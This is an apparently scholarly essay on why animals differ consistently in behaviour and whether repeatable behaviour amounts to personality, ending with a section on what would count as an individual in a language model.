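Suppose a successful risk adds one to the number of future offspring an animal expects (*V*), instead of giving it one immediately. The animal must survive to benefit, so with a 0.9 chance of survival the risk is worth taking if 0.9 × (*V* + 1) > *V*, that is, if *V* < 9. An animal that expects 5 offspring should start out bold. After four successes it expects 9 and no longer gains by taking risks. About two thirds of such animals would survive all four risks (0.9⁴ ≈ 0.66). An animal that expects 15 from the start is always shy, so the survivors end up behaving alike.

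McElreath and colleagues thought differences between individuals could last if animals lived too briefly to catch up with one another, or if a decision early in life mattered far more than anything gained later. They doubted that either condition holds for long-lived species such as humans.

Wolf and his colleagues replied that animals can use a reward to breed at once, in which case it adds nothing to their future. They also noted that long-lived animals repeatedly make decisions like the one about exploration, which can restore differences that everyday risks reduce. But they accepted that some animals should change over their lives. Hover wasps, for example, take risks when young and become cautious once they are close to inheriting the breeding position.

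Much therefore depends on what an animal gains by taking the risk. A male that displays in the open may gain a mating that day, so the reply works well in his case. A young fish that feeds in the open grows, and its larger size helps it later, so the objection is strong for feeding. Differences in boldness among social spiders fade over time, as they would if the gap in the spiders' prospects were shrinking, but growth and maturation could also explain this.

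François Massol and Pierre-André Crochet accepted that thorough and superficial explorers can coexist once both are present, but questioned whether a population of one type would ever split into two. In their analysis, this depends on how steeply exploration reduces first-year breeding. The population splits under Wolf's standard setting, but with a steeper trade-off, a population evolving by small mutations can remain a single type.

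In reply, Wolf and his colleagues ran 1,100 more simulations with trade-offs of varying steepness, and two types emerged every time. Large mutations made this possible. In one example, only mutants with an exploration intensity below 0.83 can spread in a population of thorough explorers (intensity 1), so a mutation must change intensity by more than 0.17. Mutations in the new simulations had a standard deviation of 0.3, which made many of them large enough. The reply shows that two types can emerge if such mutations occur, but biologists have measured the size of mutations' effects in only a few cases.

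The main argument doesn't depend on this model. Animals' prospects may also differ because some rank high in a hierarchy or hold a territory and others don't.

### Behaviour that reinforces itself

A state is any property of an animal that affects which behaviour serves it best, such as its expected number of offspring, body size, energy reserves, skill or parasites. Some states, such as sex, rarely change, so behaviour that depends on them should also be stable. Energy reserves can change within hours, so they can explain lasting differences in behaviour only if something maintains the differences in reserves between individuals.

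Feedback between state and behaviour could do this. *Relevance of state–behaviour feedbacks for animal welfare* (2025) describes a simple model by Andrew Sih and colleagues in which an animal's behaviour affects its later state, and its state affects its behaviour. In a stripped-down version, with everything measured as a difference from the population average:

behaviour = *a* × state

new state = old state + *b* × behaviour

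Each round multiplies the animal's difference from the average by 1 + *ab*. If *ab* is 0.1, the difference grows by 10% a round and is about 2.6 times as large after ten rounds. This is positive feedback, and it can turn a trivial difference into a large one. If *ab* is −0.1, the feedback is negative, and only about a third of the difference remains after ten rounds. (In real animals, positive feedback must stop somewhere, since a fish can grow only so big.)

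Barney Luttbeg and Sih proposed one such loop in 2010, which they called state-dependent safety. Dingemanse and Wolf (2010), in *Recent models for adaptive personality differences*, explain that it requires animals in a better state to be safer from predators, for example because they swim faster, and bold animals to improve their state more than shy ones do. A large fish can then feed in the open at less risk, so it grows larger and becomes safer still. *Animal personality in multiple stressor environments* (2024) reports that, in the model, the loop produces the most variation when both predation and food are at intermediate levels.

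Under asset protection, an animal in good condition should be shy because it has more to lose, but under state-dependent safety it should be bold because it is better at escaping. Together, the two ideas can fit almost any link between condition and boldness, so they are useful only if researchers decide beforehand which should matter more in a given species.

Other feedback loops depend on practice or companions. If an animal gets better at a tactic each time it uses it, a small early preference can become permanent. In a model of two animals that feed together for safety, the hungrier one always leaves the refuge first and returns last, yet it stays hungrier. Asset protection can also produce positive feedback if risky choices bring immediate benefits and safe ones bring later benefits. Bold animals then keep giving up future prospects for immediate gains while shy animals keep improving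 their future prospects, so lasting differences can arise even among animals that start out the same.

A feedback loop may also end when an animal's way of life changes. *Predation Risk Experienced by Tadpoles Shapes Personalities Before but Not After Metamorphosis* (2024) describes how larger tadpoles, which are less vulnerable to predators, could become bolder, eat more and grow larger still. But the effect of predators on the animals' personalities did not last after metamorphosis.

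### Hawks, doves and reputations

Selection can also maintain different behaviours if each works best when rare, which biologists call negative frequency dependence. The standard example is a game in which two animals compete for a resource. A hawk fights for it, while a dove displays but gives way if attacked. Suppose the resource is worth 4 and an injury subtracts 10. Two hawks each win half their fights and are injured in the other half, so each averages (4 − 10) / 2 = −3. Two doves each get the resource half the time.

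| Average payoff to | Against a hawk | Against a dove |
|---|---|---|
| A hawk | −3 | 4 |
| A dove | 0 | 2 |

If a share *p* of opponents play hawk, a hawk averages −3*p* + 4(1 − *p*) = 4 − 7*p*, and a dove averages 2(1 − *p*) = 2 − 2*p*. The two are equal when *p* = 0.4. If 20% play hawk, hawks average 2.6 and doves 1.6, so hawks spread. If 60% do, hawks average −0.2 and doves 0.8, so hawks decline. Selection therefore keeps both tactics in the population.

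Frequency dependence explains why aggression doesn't disappear, but not why some individuals are consistently more aggressive than others. In one population, 40% of the animals might always play hawk and the rest always play dove. In another, every animal might play hawk at random in 40% of its fights. Opponents face the same mixture in both populations, so the payoffs are the same. Yet the repeatability of aggression would be 1 in the first population and 0 in the second.

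Dall and his colleagues suggested that being watched could favour consistent behaviour. Suppose some animals watch their neighbours' fights and expect each neighbour to repeat its last move. A watcher does best to play dove against a known hawk, because 0 is better than −3, and hawk against a known dove, because 4 is better than 2. The watched animal then does best to repeat its last move. If it played hawk, the watcher will give way, so playing hawk again earns 4 and switching to dove earns only 2. If it played dove, the watcher will attack, so playing dove again earns 0 and switching to hawk earns −3.

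Dingemanse and Wolf report that a formal model later confirmed the argument for games of this kind. In the model, populations came to contain permanent hawks, permanent doves and animals that watch others. The explanation suits species whose members meet the same neighbours repeatedly. It is much less plausible for an octopus living alone, and it can't explain why sea anemones differ in how long they take to reopen after a squirt of water.

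Few researchers have directly tested frequency dependence in animal personality. Laskowski and colleagues cite a study of barnacle geese that found no advantage in having a rare level of boldness. In fruit flies, rare behavioural types survived better than common ones, but only in harsh conditions, namely crowding for aggression and poor food for foraging behaviour.

Changing conditions can preserve variation as well. Long-term studies of great tits, red squirrels, Siberian chipmunks and bighorn sheep have found that selection on behaviour varies from year to year, so no type stays the best for long. In great tits, selection may vary even more between places than between years. This can explain why a population keeps genes for both bold and shy behaviour, but not why a great tit that lives for several years doesn't adjust its behaviour as conditions change.

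### Social niches

The social niche hypothesis applies a similar idea to groups. If one member of a group always searches for food in the weeds, its companions may do better to search elsewhere. Each then gains experience in its own role, which makes switching less worthwhile.

Kate Laskowski and Alison Bell tested the hypothesis in sticklebacks. In 2013 they reported that the fish differed consistently in how they foraged, but only when being different helped them avoid competition. This result fit the hypothesis. The hypothesis also predicts that individuals should differ more as they become more familiar with the same companions, but in 2014 Laskowski and Bell found that they did not.

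The wider evidence is mixed. Social contact increased differences in aggression among field crickets, had no measurable effect on clonal mollies, and made individuals behave more like their companions in some fish and birds. The strongest apparent support came from Pruitt's papers on social spiders, which journals have retracted. Laskowski and colleagues conclude that repeated contact does not generally make individuals' behavior diverge, though it may in species whose groups stay together for a long time, unlike those of sticklebacks.

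The results may be mixed partly because animals respond to aggression in different ways. If an aggressive cricket makes its opponent back down, repeated encounters will widen the difference in aggression between them, but if it provokes the opponent to fight back, both will become aggressive and the difference will shrink.

### How much an animal's state explains

If an animal's state keeps it bold or shy, measurements of that state should help predict its behaviour. Petri Niemelä and Niels Dingemanse tested this in a 2018 meta-analysis, using body size, condition, metabolic rate and hormone levels. According to Laskowski and colleagues, these states explained only about 5% of the variation in behaviour between individuals.

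State explains 5% of the variation in behaviour between individuals, which corresponds to a correlation of about 0.22 (√0.05). Repeatability, the share of all variation that is between individuals, averaged 0.37 in the 2009 meta-analysis by Bell and colleagues. At that repeatability, state explains about 2% (0.05 × 0.37) of all the variation in behaviour.

The 5% figure does not refute the theory, because the meta-analysis covered only a few internal states. It left out expected offspring, social rank, skill and parasites, which may matter more. Many of the original studies were also poorly designed for the question. Moiron, Laskowski and Niemelä, in *Individual differences in behaviour explain variation in survival* (2020), note that about 80% of studies claiming to test theories about individuals used methods that could not do so. For example, a study that tests each fish's boldness only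 once cannot show whether heavy fish are generally bold. Still, the obvious candidates, size and metabolic rate, leave most of the variation unexplained.

Metabolic rate explains consistent differences in behaviour somewhat better than the other states do. It is more repeatable than hormone levels, and a state that changes from week to week can't keep behaviour stable for months. It is also more closely related to behaviour that gains or uses a lot of energy.

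Experiments are more informative than correlations, because a gene that affects both state and behaviour can link the two without any feedback. Salmon genetically modified to grow faster, for example, were more willing to feed near predators. Researchers usually change an animal's food supply and then test its behaviour. A 2021 meta-analysis found that poorly fed animals generally take more risks, much as the trout that lost weight on the way to Norway won more fights. Ground squirrels likewise explored less when they were in better condition. These results suggest negative feedback, since a hungry animal that takes risks to feed will stop being hungry and then have less reason to take risks.

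There are exceptions. Clonal geckos raised on little food took fewer risks than well-fed ones, although the difference faded with age. In red knots, a shorebird, individuals with heavier gizzards explored differently, but experimentally changing gizzard mass did not change exploration. Another experiment on red knots found positive feedback between gizzard mass and foraging effort, but this feedback explained little of the difference between individuals.

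A newer study shows that both kinds of feedback can operate in one animal. *State-behaviour feedbacks between boldness and food intake shape escape responses in fish* (2025) reports that bolder sticklebacks may respond better to a threat and recover sooner, which would favour state-dependent safety. But bold fish also tend to eat more, which counteracts their advantage in escaping. The net effect probably depends on how much food and how many predators there are.

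Positive feedback between state and behaviour explains consistent differences well in theory, but it has little experimental support so far. Most experiments change an animal's state and measure its behaviour, which tests only half of the loop. To test the other half, researchers would have to change the behaviour, for example by training shy fish to feed in the open, and then see whether the fish grew faster and stayed bold after the training stopped.

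### Live fast, die young

The pace-of-life hypothesis combines several of these ideas. Biologists first used it to compare species. Mice, for example, breed early and die young, while elephants breed late and live long. In 2010 Denis Réale and colleagues applied it to individuals within a species. "Fast" individuals should grow quickly, breed early, be bold and aggressive, and die young, while "slow" ones should be cautious and live longer. If both types leave about the same number of offspring over their lives, selection will keep both.

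*Paceless life?* (Royauté, Berdal and colleagues, 2018) combined 179 correlations between behaviour and either life history or physiology, taken from 42 articles. The signs were set so that a positive correlation always supported the hypothesis. The average correlation was 0.06, with a margin of error that includes zero.

| Group of estimates | Average correlation | Margin of error |
|---|---|---|
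| All | 0.06 | −0.01 to 0.14 |
| Invertebrates | 0.23 | 0.07 to 0.37 |
| Vertebrates | 0.02 | −0.06 to 0.10 |
| Females | −0.16 | −0.30 to 0.00 |
| Males | 0.01 | −0.13 to 0.15 |
| Between measured traits | 0.10 | 0.02 to 0.18 |
| Between genetic effects | −0.09 | −0.17 to −0.01 |
| Behaviour and growth rate | 0.23 | 0.03 to 0.41 |

The genetic correlations are the strongest evidence against the hypothesis. As Chang (2024) points out, it assumes that gene variants which increase growth or fertility may also shorten life. Behaviour should then be genetically correlated with these traits, but the average correlation was slightly in the opposite direction to the one predicted. Individual studies can also conflict with the hypothesis. In one cricket species, genes for more exploration were associated with a shorter life, as predicted, but genes for more aggression were associated with a longer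 one.

Support for the hypothesis was strongest in invertebrates and for growth rate. Even there, a correlation of 0.23 means that one trait accounts for only about 5% of the variation in the other. Royauté and colleagues warn that some of these groups contain few studies and species. The link with growth also fits Judy Stamps's narrower idea that fast-growing individuals need more food and so take more risks to get it. Her idea does not require bold animals to differ in hormones or immune systems.

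Moiron and colleagues tested the claim that bold animals die young. They collected the original data from 27 studies wherever they could and reanalysed them to separate differences between individuals from changes within each individual. With one more published study, this gave 125 correlations from 24 species. They counted high boldness, activity, exploration and aggression as risky behaviour.

On average, risk-takers did not die sooner. The correlation between risky behaviour and survival was 0.07, not clearly different from zero. It was −0.04 in the laboratory but 0.16 in the wild, where risk-takers tended to live longer, the opposite of the prediction. When the direction of the link was ignored, behaviour explained about 4.4% of the variation in survival. This is weak evidence that behaviour matters, because such a figure can't fall below zero even if the positive and negative correlations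 cancel out.

Jonathan Pruitt is among the people thanked for sharing data, which makes the exact figures less reliable. The result from the wild is probably more reliable than the laboratory result, because almost all the wild studies were of birds and small mammals, and Pruitt worked mainly on spiders.

Risk-takers may live longer in the wild even if taking risks is dangerous. Suppose each risky habit shortens an animal's life by a month. Without any such habits, an animal on a rich territory might live 30 months and one on a poor territory 20. If the first has six risky habits and the second has two, the first lives 24 months and the second 18, so the bolder animal lives longer even though its habits shortened its life more. Moiron and colleagues favour an explanation of this kind, in which risk-takers are in better condition to begin with or get better food. Bold animals are also easier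 to recapture, which can make them appear to survive better, but the team excluded studies where this bias was likely.

If animals in good condition are bolder, that fits state-dependent safety better than asset protection, which predicts that animals with the best prospects will be the most careful. But a correlation can't show whether good condition made the animals bold or boldness improved their condition.

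### Constraint and chance

Individuals may also be consistent because their biology limits how much their behaviour can vary. If one hormone or gene affects both fighting and feeding, selection may be unable to change one without the other. In sticklebacks, some of the same genes affect aggression at different ages, which partly explains why aggressive young fish become aggressive adults. In several bird species, males with more testosterone put more effort into mating and less into caring for their young. An animal that could adjust each behaviour separately might do better, but the necessary mutations may not have occurred, or the extra brain tissue may use too much energy.

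Constraint cannot be the whole explanation, because links between behaviours can vary within a species. Bold sticklebacks tend to be aggressive in populations that live with many predators, but not in populations that live in safety, whereas a fixed connection would appear in both. Exposure to predators can also strengthen the link within a single population. It is unclear whether predators kill fish with the wrong combination of boldness and aggression or cause the survivors to change their behaviour.

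Evolutionary theorists have sometimes underestimated the role of chance during development. A single random event, such as an accident in the wiring of a fly's brain, can make an animal's behaviour consistent for as long as the effects last, even if the consistency doesn't benefit the animal. Wolf argues in his thesis that if differences were due only to random noise, an individual's behaviour would not be correlated over time or across situations. This is true of noise that arises afresh each day, but not of random events with lasting effects.

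Selection can still act on such noise, because genes affect how widely flies of the same line differ in turning bias. It could favour more or less variation. It might also leave the variation largely unchanged, because making every brain precisely alike could take more resources than the benefit justifies.

Differences may also persist because selection against them is weak. If bold and shy animals survive about equally well, as the meta-analysis of survival suggests, selection may remove differences no faster than mutation creates them. However, evolutionary success also depends on reproduction, and bold and shy animals may differ more in how many young they raise. Strong opposing pressures that balance out could look the same as no selection. To distinguish weak selection from balanced pressures, researchers need to test the behaviour of the same animals repeatedly and count their surviving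 young, over enough time to include good and bad years.

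## Whether repeatable behaviour is enough for personality

Behavioural ecologists mostly measure animal personality in the same way, but they don't agree on what the term means. In early 2020, Sánchez-Tójar, Moiron and Niemelä asked 430 researchers to choose between five definitions from the literature (*Ambiguous terminology in animal personality research*). The most popular, with 43.5% of the votes, was consistent differences between individuals "across time and/or contexts", which doesn't specify how much consistency personality requires. No other definition got more than 18%.

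Researchers also disagree about what repeatability (R) means. About 69% of those asked said that it shows how consistent or predictable individuals are, but it also depends on how much individuals differ from one another. Readers need the variance both within and among individuals to separate these two effects, and only 27 of the 88 recent articles that Sánchez-Tójar and colleagues reviewed reported both.

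### The conditions that animal studies set

Whatever definition researchers prefer, a convincing study of animal personality meets four conditions:

- The researchers can recognise each individual when they test it again, for example by a paint mark, a separate tank or a photograph of the rock beside it.
- They have other individuals of the same kind to compare it with.
- They give every individual the same test more than once.
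- The individuals keep their differences from one test to the next.

Laskowski and colleagues consider repeated measurement of the same individuals the most important requirement, and cite a 2020 paper by Niels Dingemanse and Jonathan Wright on this point.

It is less obvious that a personality trait requires a population. Kaiser and Müller, in *What Is an Animal Personality?*, regard a trait as a disposition, a property that shows only under certain conditions. A glass is breakable even while it sits on a shelf, and a fish may be bold even when nothing threatens it. But their definition also requires the animal to belong to a population whose members score differently. By that definition, if every other fish in a lake died, the last one would no longer have a personality trait, even though it behaved as before. It seems better to treat the population as a condition for finding a trait than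 as part of what the trait is. If a fish takes 20 seconds to leave a shelter, we can't tell whether it is bold until we know how long other fish take.

Some researchers also require that individuals keep their rank order when the situation changes, or that one behaviour predicts another. Those who study coping styles also look for a physiological basis. The table shows which of these conditions the main cases meet. "Not shown" means the studies discussed here provide no good evidence either way.

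| Case | How long differences lasted | Same behaviour in other contexts | Link with other behaviour | Physical basis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dumpling squid | Within each stage of life | No | Not shown | Not shown |
| Gloomy octopuses | Within a day | Within a day | Not shown | Not shown |
| Rainbow trout | Five months (cortisol) | Fights reversed after a move | Cortisol predicted fights | Hormonal response |
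| Clonal mollies | Ten weeks | Not shown | Not shown | Not shown |
| Fruit flies (turning bias) | Four weeks | Yes | Little | Brain region identified |
| Social spiders (boldness) | Weeks, then faded | Not shown | Not with hunting | Not shown |
| Ant colonies (several species) | About seven weeks | Yes (activity) | Foraging and defence | Not shown |
| Sea anemones | Three weeks | Not shown | Not shown | Not shown |
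| Roundworms | Throughout development | Not shown | Not shown | Serotonin involved |
| Bacteria | Up to a cell's lifetime | Not shown | Tumbling predicted climbing speed | Protein numbers |

How readily people credit an animal with personality is a poor guide to which conditions for personality it meets. Aquarium keepers name their octopuses, but the differences between individual gloomy octopuses did not persist from one test day to the next. The physical basis of such differences is clearer in bacteria than in squid or social spiders. The anemones had a very high repeatability of 0.84, but the researchers measured only one response in one situation.

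None of the studies required language, self-report or even a brain, which anemones lack. Nor did any researcher have to prove that an animal experiences anything.

### Thermostats and uneven robots

Critics can object that conditions this low let in almost anything. Suppose a factory makes 50 thermostats with slightly inaccurate sensors, all set to switch the heating on at 18°C. An engineer cools each one several times and records the true temperature at which it responds. The thermostats' averages have a standard deviation of 1°C, while a single thermostat varies by only 0.2°C from test to test. Variance is the square of the standard deviation, so

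R = 1² / (1² + 0.2²) = 1 / 1.04 ≈ 0.96

The thermostats' repeatability is higher than the anemones'. Each thermostat can be identified by its serial number, there are plenty to compare, and their differences may last for years, so they meet all four basic conditions.

Small robots can also differ consistently in how they behave. If a robot's wheels are 10 centimetres apart and the right one turns 5% faster than the left, it will circle to the left with a radius of about two metres. Others from the same batch will curve to the right. Their turning biases are much like those of fruit flies, and would show in a maze as well as on an open floor. If anemones and bacteria have personalities because they differ consistently, it is hard to see why thermostats and robots don't, and if they do, saying that something has a personality seems to explain nothing about it.

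*Does the field of animal personality provide any new insights* (Beekman and Jordan, 2017) makes a similar argument about real animals. A honeybee larva becomes a queen or a worker depending on its food, and the two behave differently in every situation for the rest of their lives. These differences would satisfy even a strict definition of personality, but Beekman and Jordan think it would be absurd to say that queens and workers differ in personality. Researchers could avoid this result by comparing workers only with other workers, but they would then need a reason to exclude differences due to early feeding in honeybees and include them in other animals.

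Beekman and Jordan also point out that nobody has set a minimum repeatability for personality. They conclude that no data could show that an animal lacks a personality. That conclusion is too strong for any particular behaviour, because researchers can test whether R is distinguishable from zero. In the gloomy octopuses, R was not distinguishable from zero from one test day to the next. But the researchers called this result "episodic personality", which is the kind of loose usage that Beekman and Jordan complain about. Grinsted was stricter and doubted that social spiders had personalities once their differences in boldness faded.

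The objection that the word "personality" explains nothing is harder to answer. White-throated sparrows have either a white or a tan stripe on the crown. White males are more aggressive, intrude more on their neighbours' territories and do less for their young. Calling white males bold and tan males shy would only redescribe their behaviour. Beekman and Jordan explain the difference by a cluster of linked genes. Both types persist because white birds mostly pair with tan ones and the two kinds of male reproduce equally well.

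Using the label as an explanation can also be circular. If we call a fish bold because it leaves its shelter quickly, its boldness can't explain why it leaves quickly. Beekman and Jordan regard "boldness" as a marketing term for measurements such as speed and distance, and want biologists to abandon "animal personality". *Animal personalities*, a comment that supports them, calls the term an "empty placeholder" in its subtitle.

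### A measuring tool without psychology

The objection is strongest if "personality" is meant to describe an animal's mind. On a thin definition, personality is only a consistent difference in behaviour between individuals. A thick definition also requires the difference to involve emotion or thought.

In *There is no special sauce*, Bell (2017) defends the thin definition against Beekman and Jordan. Researchers measure the same animals more than once and calculate how much they vary. They don't assume that the animals have sophisticated thoughts or feelings, and they leave open what causes the differences and how long they last. Bell blames much of the confusion on human psychology, from which biologists borrowed the word "personality".

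Thermostats clearly have personality in this sense, and Bell could easily accept that, because a formula for comparing variances works on any set of objects. Biologists apply it to animals in particular because they want to know why natural selection has not removed the differences between individuals. That question doesn't arise for thermostats, since they don't reproduce.

The thin definition has also improved experiments, according to Andrew Sih in a comment published after Bell's. In the early 2000s, a typical study of predation might have exposed six groups of ten fish to signs of a predator and compared them with six unexposed groups of ten. Like the comparison of fed and starved spiders, this design is limited because no fish experiences both conditions. Researchers who study personality now routinely test the same fish in both.

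This defends the measurements well but gives only weak support for using the word "personality". Bell complains about titles such as "Personality affects learning ability" on papers that found only a correlation between learning and one measure of behaviour, often boldness. Readers will naturally take such a title to mean more. Laskowski and colleagues prefer the term "consistent individual behavioral variation". It is clumsy, but it avoids the problem raised by the thermostat, because nobody would be surprised that thermostats differ consistently from one another.

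### Structure and causes

Other researchers keep the word "personality" but require more than one repeatable behaviour. Kaiser and Müller set three criteria, the most demanding of which is consistency across contexts. Different behaviours that indicate the trait must be correlated, and the animal must show at least two of them in different contexts.

Mustard leaf beetles meet this standard. Beetles that approach a new object quickly also recover sooner from playing dead and spend more time in the open. The distance a beetle covers in the same open arena reflects a separate trait, activity. The definition can therefore show that two measurements from a single test reflect different traits.

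Many studies do less than this. Kaiser and Müller examined 30 studies of boldness and found that some measured only one behaviour and others up to six. A surprising number gave no reason for thinking the behaviour indicated boldness. Kaiser and Müller accept that researchers often can't, for practical reasons, test every behaviour in several contexts, but they still want at least two behaviours and two contexts.

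By this standard, the startle experiment did not establish a personality trait in anemones. A basic thermostat also fails, because it does only one thing. A thermostat that controls both heating and air conditioning and sounds a frost alarm would meet every part of Kaiser and Müller's definition except the requirement to be an animal. If its sensor reads 1°C too low, the heating comes on at 19°C instead of 18°C, the cooling at 27°C instead of 26°C, and the alarm at 4°C instead of 3°C. A thermostat's error in any one of these tests therefore predicts its errors in the other two, which gives it three repeatable, correlated behaviours in three contexts.

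The same problem can arise in animals. Beekman and Jordan suggest that some behavioural syndromes are really one behaviour measured several times. A fast-moving animal tends to leave its shelter sooner, cover more ground and reach a new object earlier, much as one faulty sensor affects three functions. This can't explain every case, since even a fruit fly's walking speeds in two different arenas can be almost unrelated. Still, correlations between several tests are not necessarily evidence of anything complicated.

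Researchers who study coping styles, unlike Kaiser and Müller, require a cause, such as the hormonal response that Pottinger and Carrick selected for in trout. Requiring a cause makes a claim about personality more informative and easier to test, but it doesn't exclude machines. An engineer can open a thermostat and measure the error in its sensor, which explains the thermostat's behaviour better than biologists can explain the behaviour of almost any animal.

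Beekman and Jordan draw the opposite conclusion from mechanisms, arguing that a known cause makes the word "personality" unnecessary. Dominant males of the African cichlid *Astatotilapia burtoni* are bright, aggressive and fast, while subordinate males are duller, slower and submissive. When a male changes rank, his behaviour, hormones and brain gene activity soon change too. Biologists understand this process well and have not needed to describe it as personality. The cichlids are a weak example, though, because behaviour that reverses with a male's rank is a poor candidate for a lasting trait.

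In most species, biologists don't have a mechanism that could replace the trait. At an average repeatability, the bodily states in Niemelä and Dingemanse's meta-analysis correlate at only about 0.14 with an animal's score on a single test, whereas its score on an earlier test correlates at 0.37. The comparison is rough because the figures come from different collections of studies, but it suggests that past behaviour usually predicts an animal's score better than these bodily measurements do. A trait can therefore be useful for prediction even when it doesn't explain the behaviour.

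### Whether a test measures what its name suggests

Psychologists, by contrast, tend to treat a trait as a construct, something they can't observe directly and must infer from several kinds of evidence. Gosling and Vazire (2002), in *Are we barking up the right tree?*, argue that researchers must establish that the idea of personality is tenable in animals before using animals to learn about human personality. They take their criteria from the person–situation debate, a long dispute among psychologists over how much people's behaviour depends on their personality and how much on their circumstances.

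Carter, Feeney and colleagues (2012), in *Animal personality*, apply psychologists' methods to behavioural ecology. They use the example of an archer to distinguish reliability from validity. The archer is reliable if all the arrows land close together, but the shots are valid only if they land near the centre of the target. Repeatability measures only reliability, so an animal may get the same score every week on a test that is meant to measure boldness but measures something else.

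A researcher gave guppies three tests meant to measure boldness. Fish that left a shelter quickly also tended to behave boldly in an open arena, but neither result was related to how they reacted to a new object. The researcher concluded that the object test should not be used to measure boldness in guppies. It may also be that guppies are bold in some situations and not in others. The correlations alone are not enough to tell which explanation is right.

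To make such results easier to interpret, Carter and colleagues recommend predicting which tests should agree. If a new-object test measures exploration, its scores should correlate with exploration of an open arena but not with aggression. If it measures boldness, they should correlate with aggression but not with exploration. Psychologists call agreement between tests of the same trait convergent validity, and a lack of correlation between tests of different traits discriminant validity. Even then, two tests may agree only because they use similar methods, such as recording how soon an animal starts to move.

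Without such checks, researchers can easily give two traits the same name, which psychologists call the jingle fallacy, or give one trait two names, the jangle fallacy. Open-arena tests are especially prone to this. An animal that enters the arena freely may be exploring it, while one that an experimenter puts there may be anxious and trying to escape.

Validation works well on the thermostat. Suppose we call thermostats that heat early "cautious", because they respond before the room gets very cold. A cautious thermostat should also sound its frost alarm early and start cooling early, before the room gets too hot. The alarm does sound early, but the cooling starts late, so the label fails. The description "its sensor reads low" correctly predicts all three results. Validation therefore rules out the psychological label but confirms that the thermostat has a stable property with several effects.

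Biologists could do more of this, but not for every species. Bell notes that psychologists have spent 30 years debating how best to describe the main differences among humans alone. Biologists can't do the same for millions of species. It is more realistic to expect anyone who uses a word such as "boldness" to support it with at least one other test of boldness in that species.

### Thick definitions

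Adolphs and Xu (2024), in *Which animals have personality?*, defend a demanding definition. They would attribute personality to an animal only when its behaviour is complex enough for us to infer several psychological processes, such as emotion, attention and decision-making, and when personality helps to explain how these processes differ between individuals. By this definition, a limp, a tremor or a fast running speed doesn't qualify, however consistent it is, and neither does a good memory by itself.

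They are confident that monkeys and dogs have personalities, think rodents probably do, and treat fish and octopuses as borderline cases. They exclude sea anemones on present evidence. By the same reasoning, bacteria and thermostats have no personality, and a fly's turning bias looks more like a physical quirk, such as a limp, than a personality trait.

Unlike most biologists, Adolphs and Xu also count too much consistency as evidence against personality. An extravert may talk a great deal at a party and very little at a funeral, and still talk more than most people at both. A hand tremor that is the same in every situation is a neurological symptom rather than a personality trait. Adolphs and Xu therefore look for behaviour that changes with the situation but follows a recognisable pattern for each individual. On this view, the anemones' R of 0.84 is not evidence of personality, and researchers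 would have to test the animals in very different situations to look for such a pattern.

Adolphs and Xu give a 2019 experiment by Oren Forkosh and colleagues as an example of how to find these patterns. Forkosh's team filmed groups of mice for several days in a varied enclosure and measured 60 features of their behaviour. A computer then searched for the most repeatable scores, meaning weighted combinations of these features that differed as much as possible between mice and as little as possible within each mouse. It found four, which remained stable as the mice developed and when their companions changed. The team confirmed the four scores with separate data, which matters because such a search will always find something that looks repeatable in the data it uses. The scores were also related to differences in gene activity in the brain.

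The experiment shows that mice differ in rich and lasting ways, and it did not depend on human ideas about boldness or sociability. But the same kind of search would also find stable differences between machines. We would still have to show that the four stable scores reflect psychological processes before calling them a personality in the thick sense.

Adolphs and Xu justify psychological terms partly by their efficiency, since it is much easier to predict what people will do from their extraversion than from a description of their neurons. This criterion excludes a simple thermostat, because "the sensor reads low" is both simpler and more accurate than any psychological description. The criterion works less well for complicated machines. The easiest way to predict a robot with a long and badly documented program might be to call it cautious, but that would not show that the robot feels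 fear. Efficiency also depends on how much the observer knows, so the same robot could stop qualifying as having a personality once someone documents its program. Adolphs and Xu acknowledge that it is an open question how much psychology an animal needs.

### Real differences, traits and minds

People who argue about animal personality often treat three questions as one.

The easiest question is whether a difference between individuals is real. Repeated tests can show this if the data are genuine and researchers have ruled out lasting differences in the surroundings. The thermostats differ in any room, but the anemones might stop differing if researchers moved them all to identical tanks.

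Whether a real difference is also a trait depends on how long it lasts and how much other behaviour it predicts, and neither has a natural cut-off. Individual dumpling squid behave consistently under threat, but that consistency does not extend to feeding. It is therefore reasonable to say they have a narrow trait, but misleading to call one of them bold without naming the situation.

Repeatability can't settle whether an individual has a mind. A thermostat has a stable character of sorts, but that gives us no reason to think it has a mind. Nor should we doubt that the gloomy octopuses have minds because they showed no lasting boldness, since an animal that learns and reconsiders might well be less predictable than one that can't. In *Individual behavioral phenotypes*, Uher likewise argues that behavioural syndromes are not analogues of personality.

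A personality trait requires some kind of mind under a thick definition but not under a thin one. Two biologists can therefore agree on every measurement of an anemone and still disagree about whether it has a personality, and more tests with squirts of water would not settle the disagreement.

The thin definition is good enough for studying how individuals differ and how natural selection acts on them. But for a single repeatable response, it is better to name the measurement, such as "time to reopen", as Laskowski and colleagues advise, than to speak of personality. The term "personality trait" is more informative when a score also predicts what the individual does in a different kind of test. The three-function thermostat would still meet this standard, but that does no harm as long as nobody treats the term as evidence of thoughts or feelings.

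## What would count as an individual in a language model

To test whether a spider is bold, a biologist first marks it with a dot of paint so that it can be recognised in the next test. It is much less clear what to mark in a language model. A model is a very large set of numbers, called weights, which its developer sets by training it on text and then usually leaves unchanged. Given a passage of text, the model assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or part of a word). A program picks one token, adds it to the text and runs the model again. The developer runs copies of the model on many computers, and each copy handles many conversations at once.

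*Challenging the Validity of Personality Tests for Large Language Models* (2023) asks whether OpenAI's GPT-4 is one individual whose answers vary or a population in which each answer comes from a different member. Earlier researchers had treated models both ways. Asking the model is unlikely to settle this. *The Role of Self-Concept In Language Models* (2026) lists five things a model's "I" could refer to, including its weights, a single instance and its whole family of models, and describes training models on each.

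### Four candidates

The trained model is the most obvious candidate, because its weights stay the same from one conversation to the next. *Machine individuality* (2026) treats each model as an individual and compares many of them on the same material. Another candidate is the instance, which is one running conversation with a model. A third is the persona, a character that a model presents because a prompt describes it ("you are a cautious accountant") or because the developer trained the model to present it. A fourth is the family, a series of models from one developer, which can outlast its members as an ant colony can.

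| Candidate | Population | Repeated test | Variation within the individual |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained model | Other models | New conversations with different wordings and tasks | Differences between its answers |
| Instance | Other conversations with the same model | Several tests in one conversation, or on copies of it | Changes during the conversation |
| Persona | Other personas on the same model | The same persona in new conversations | Differences between those conversations |
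| Family | Other developers' families | Tests of successive models | Differences between its models |

If a model is blunt when prompted to be a drill sergeant and gentle when prompted to be a nurse, researchers who count the model as the individual would call its behavior inconsistent, while those who count each persona as an individual would see a difference between two individuals.

### Instances compared with clones

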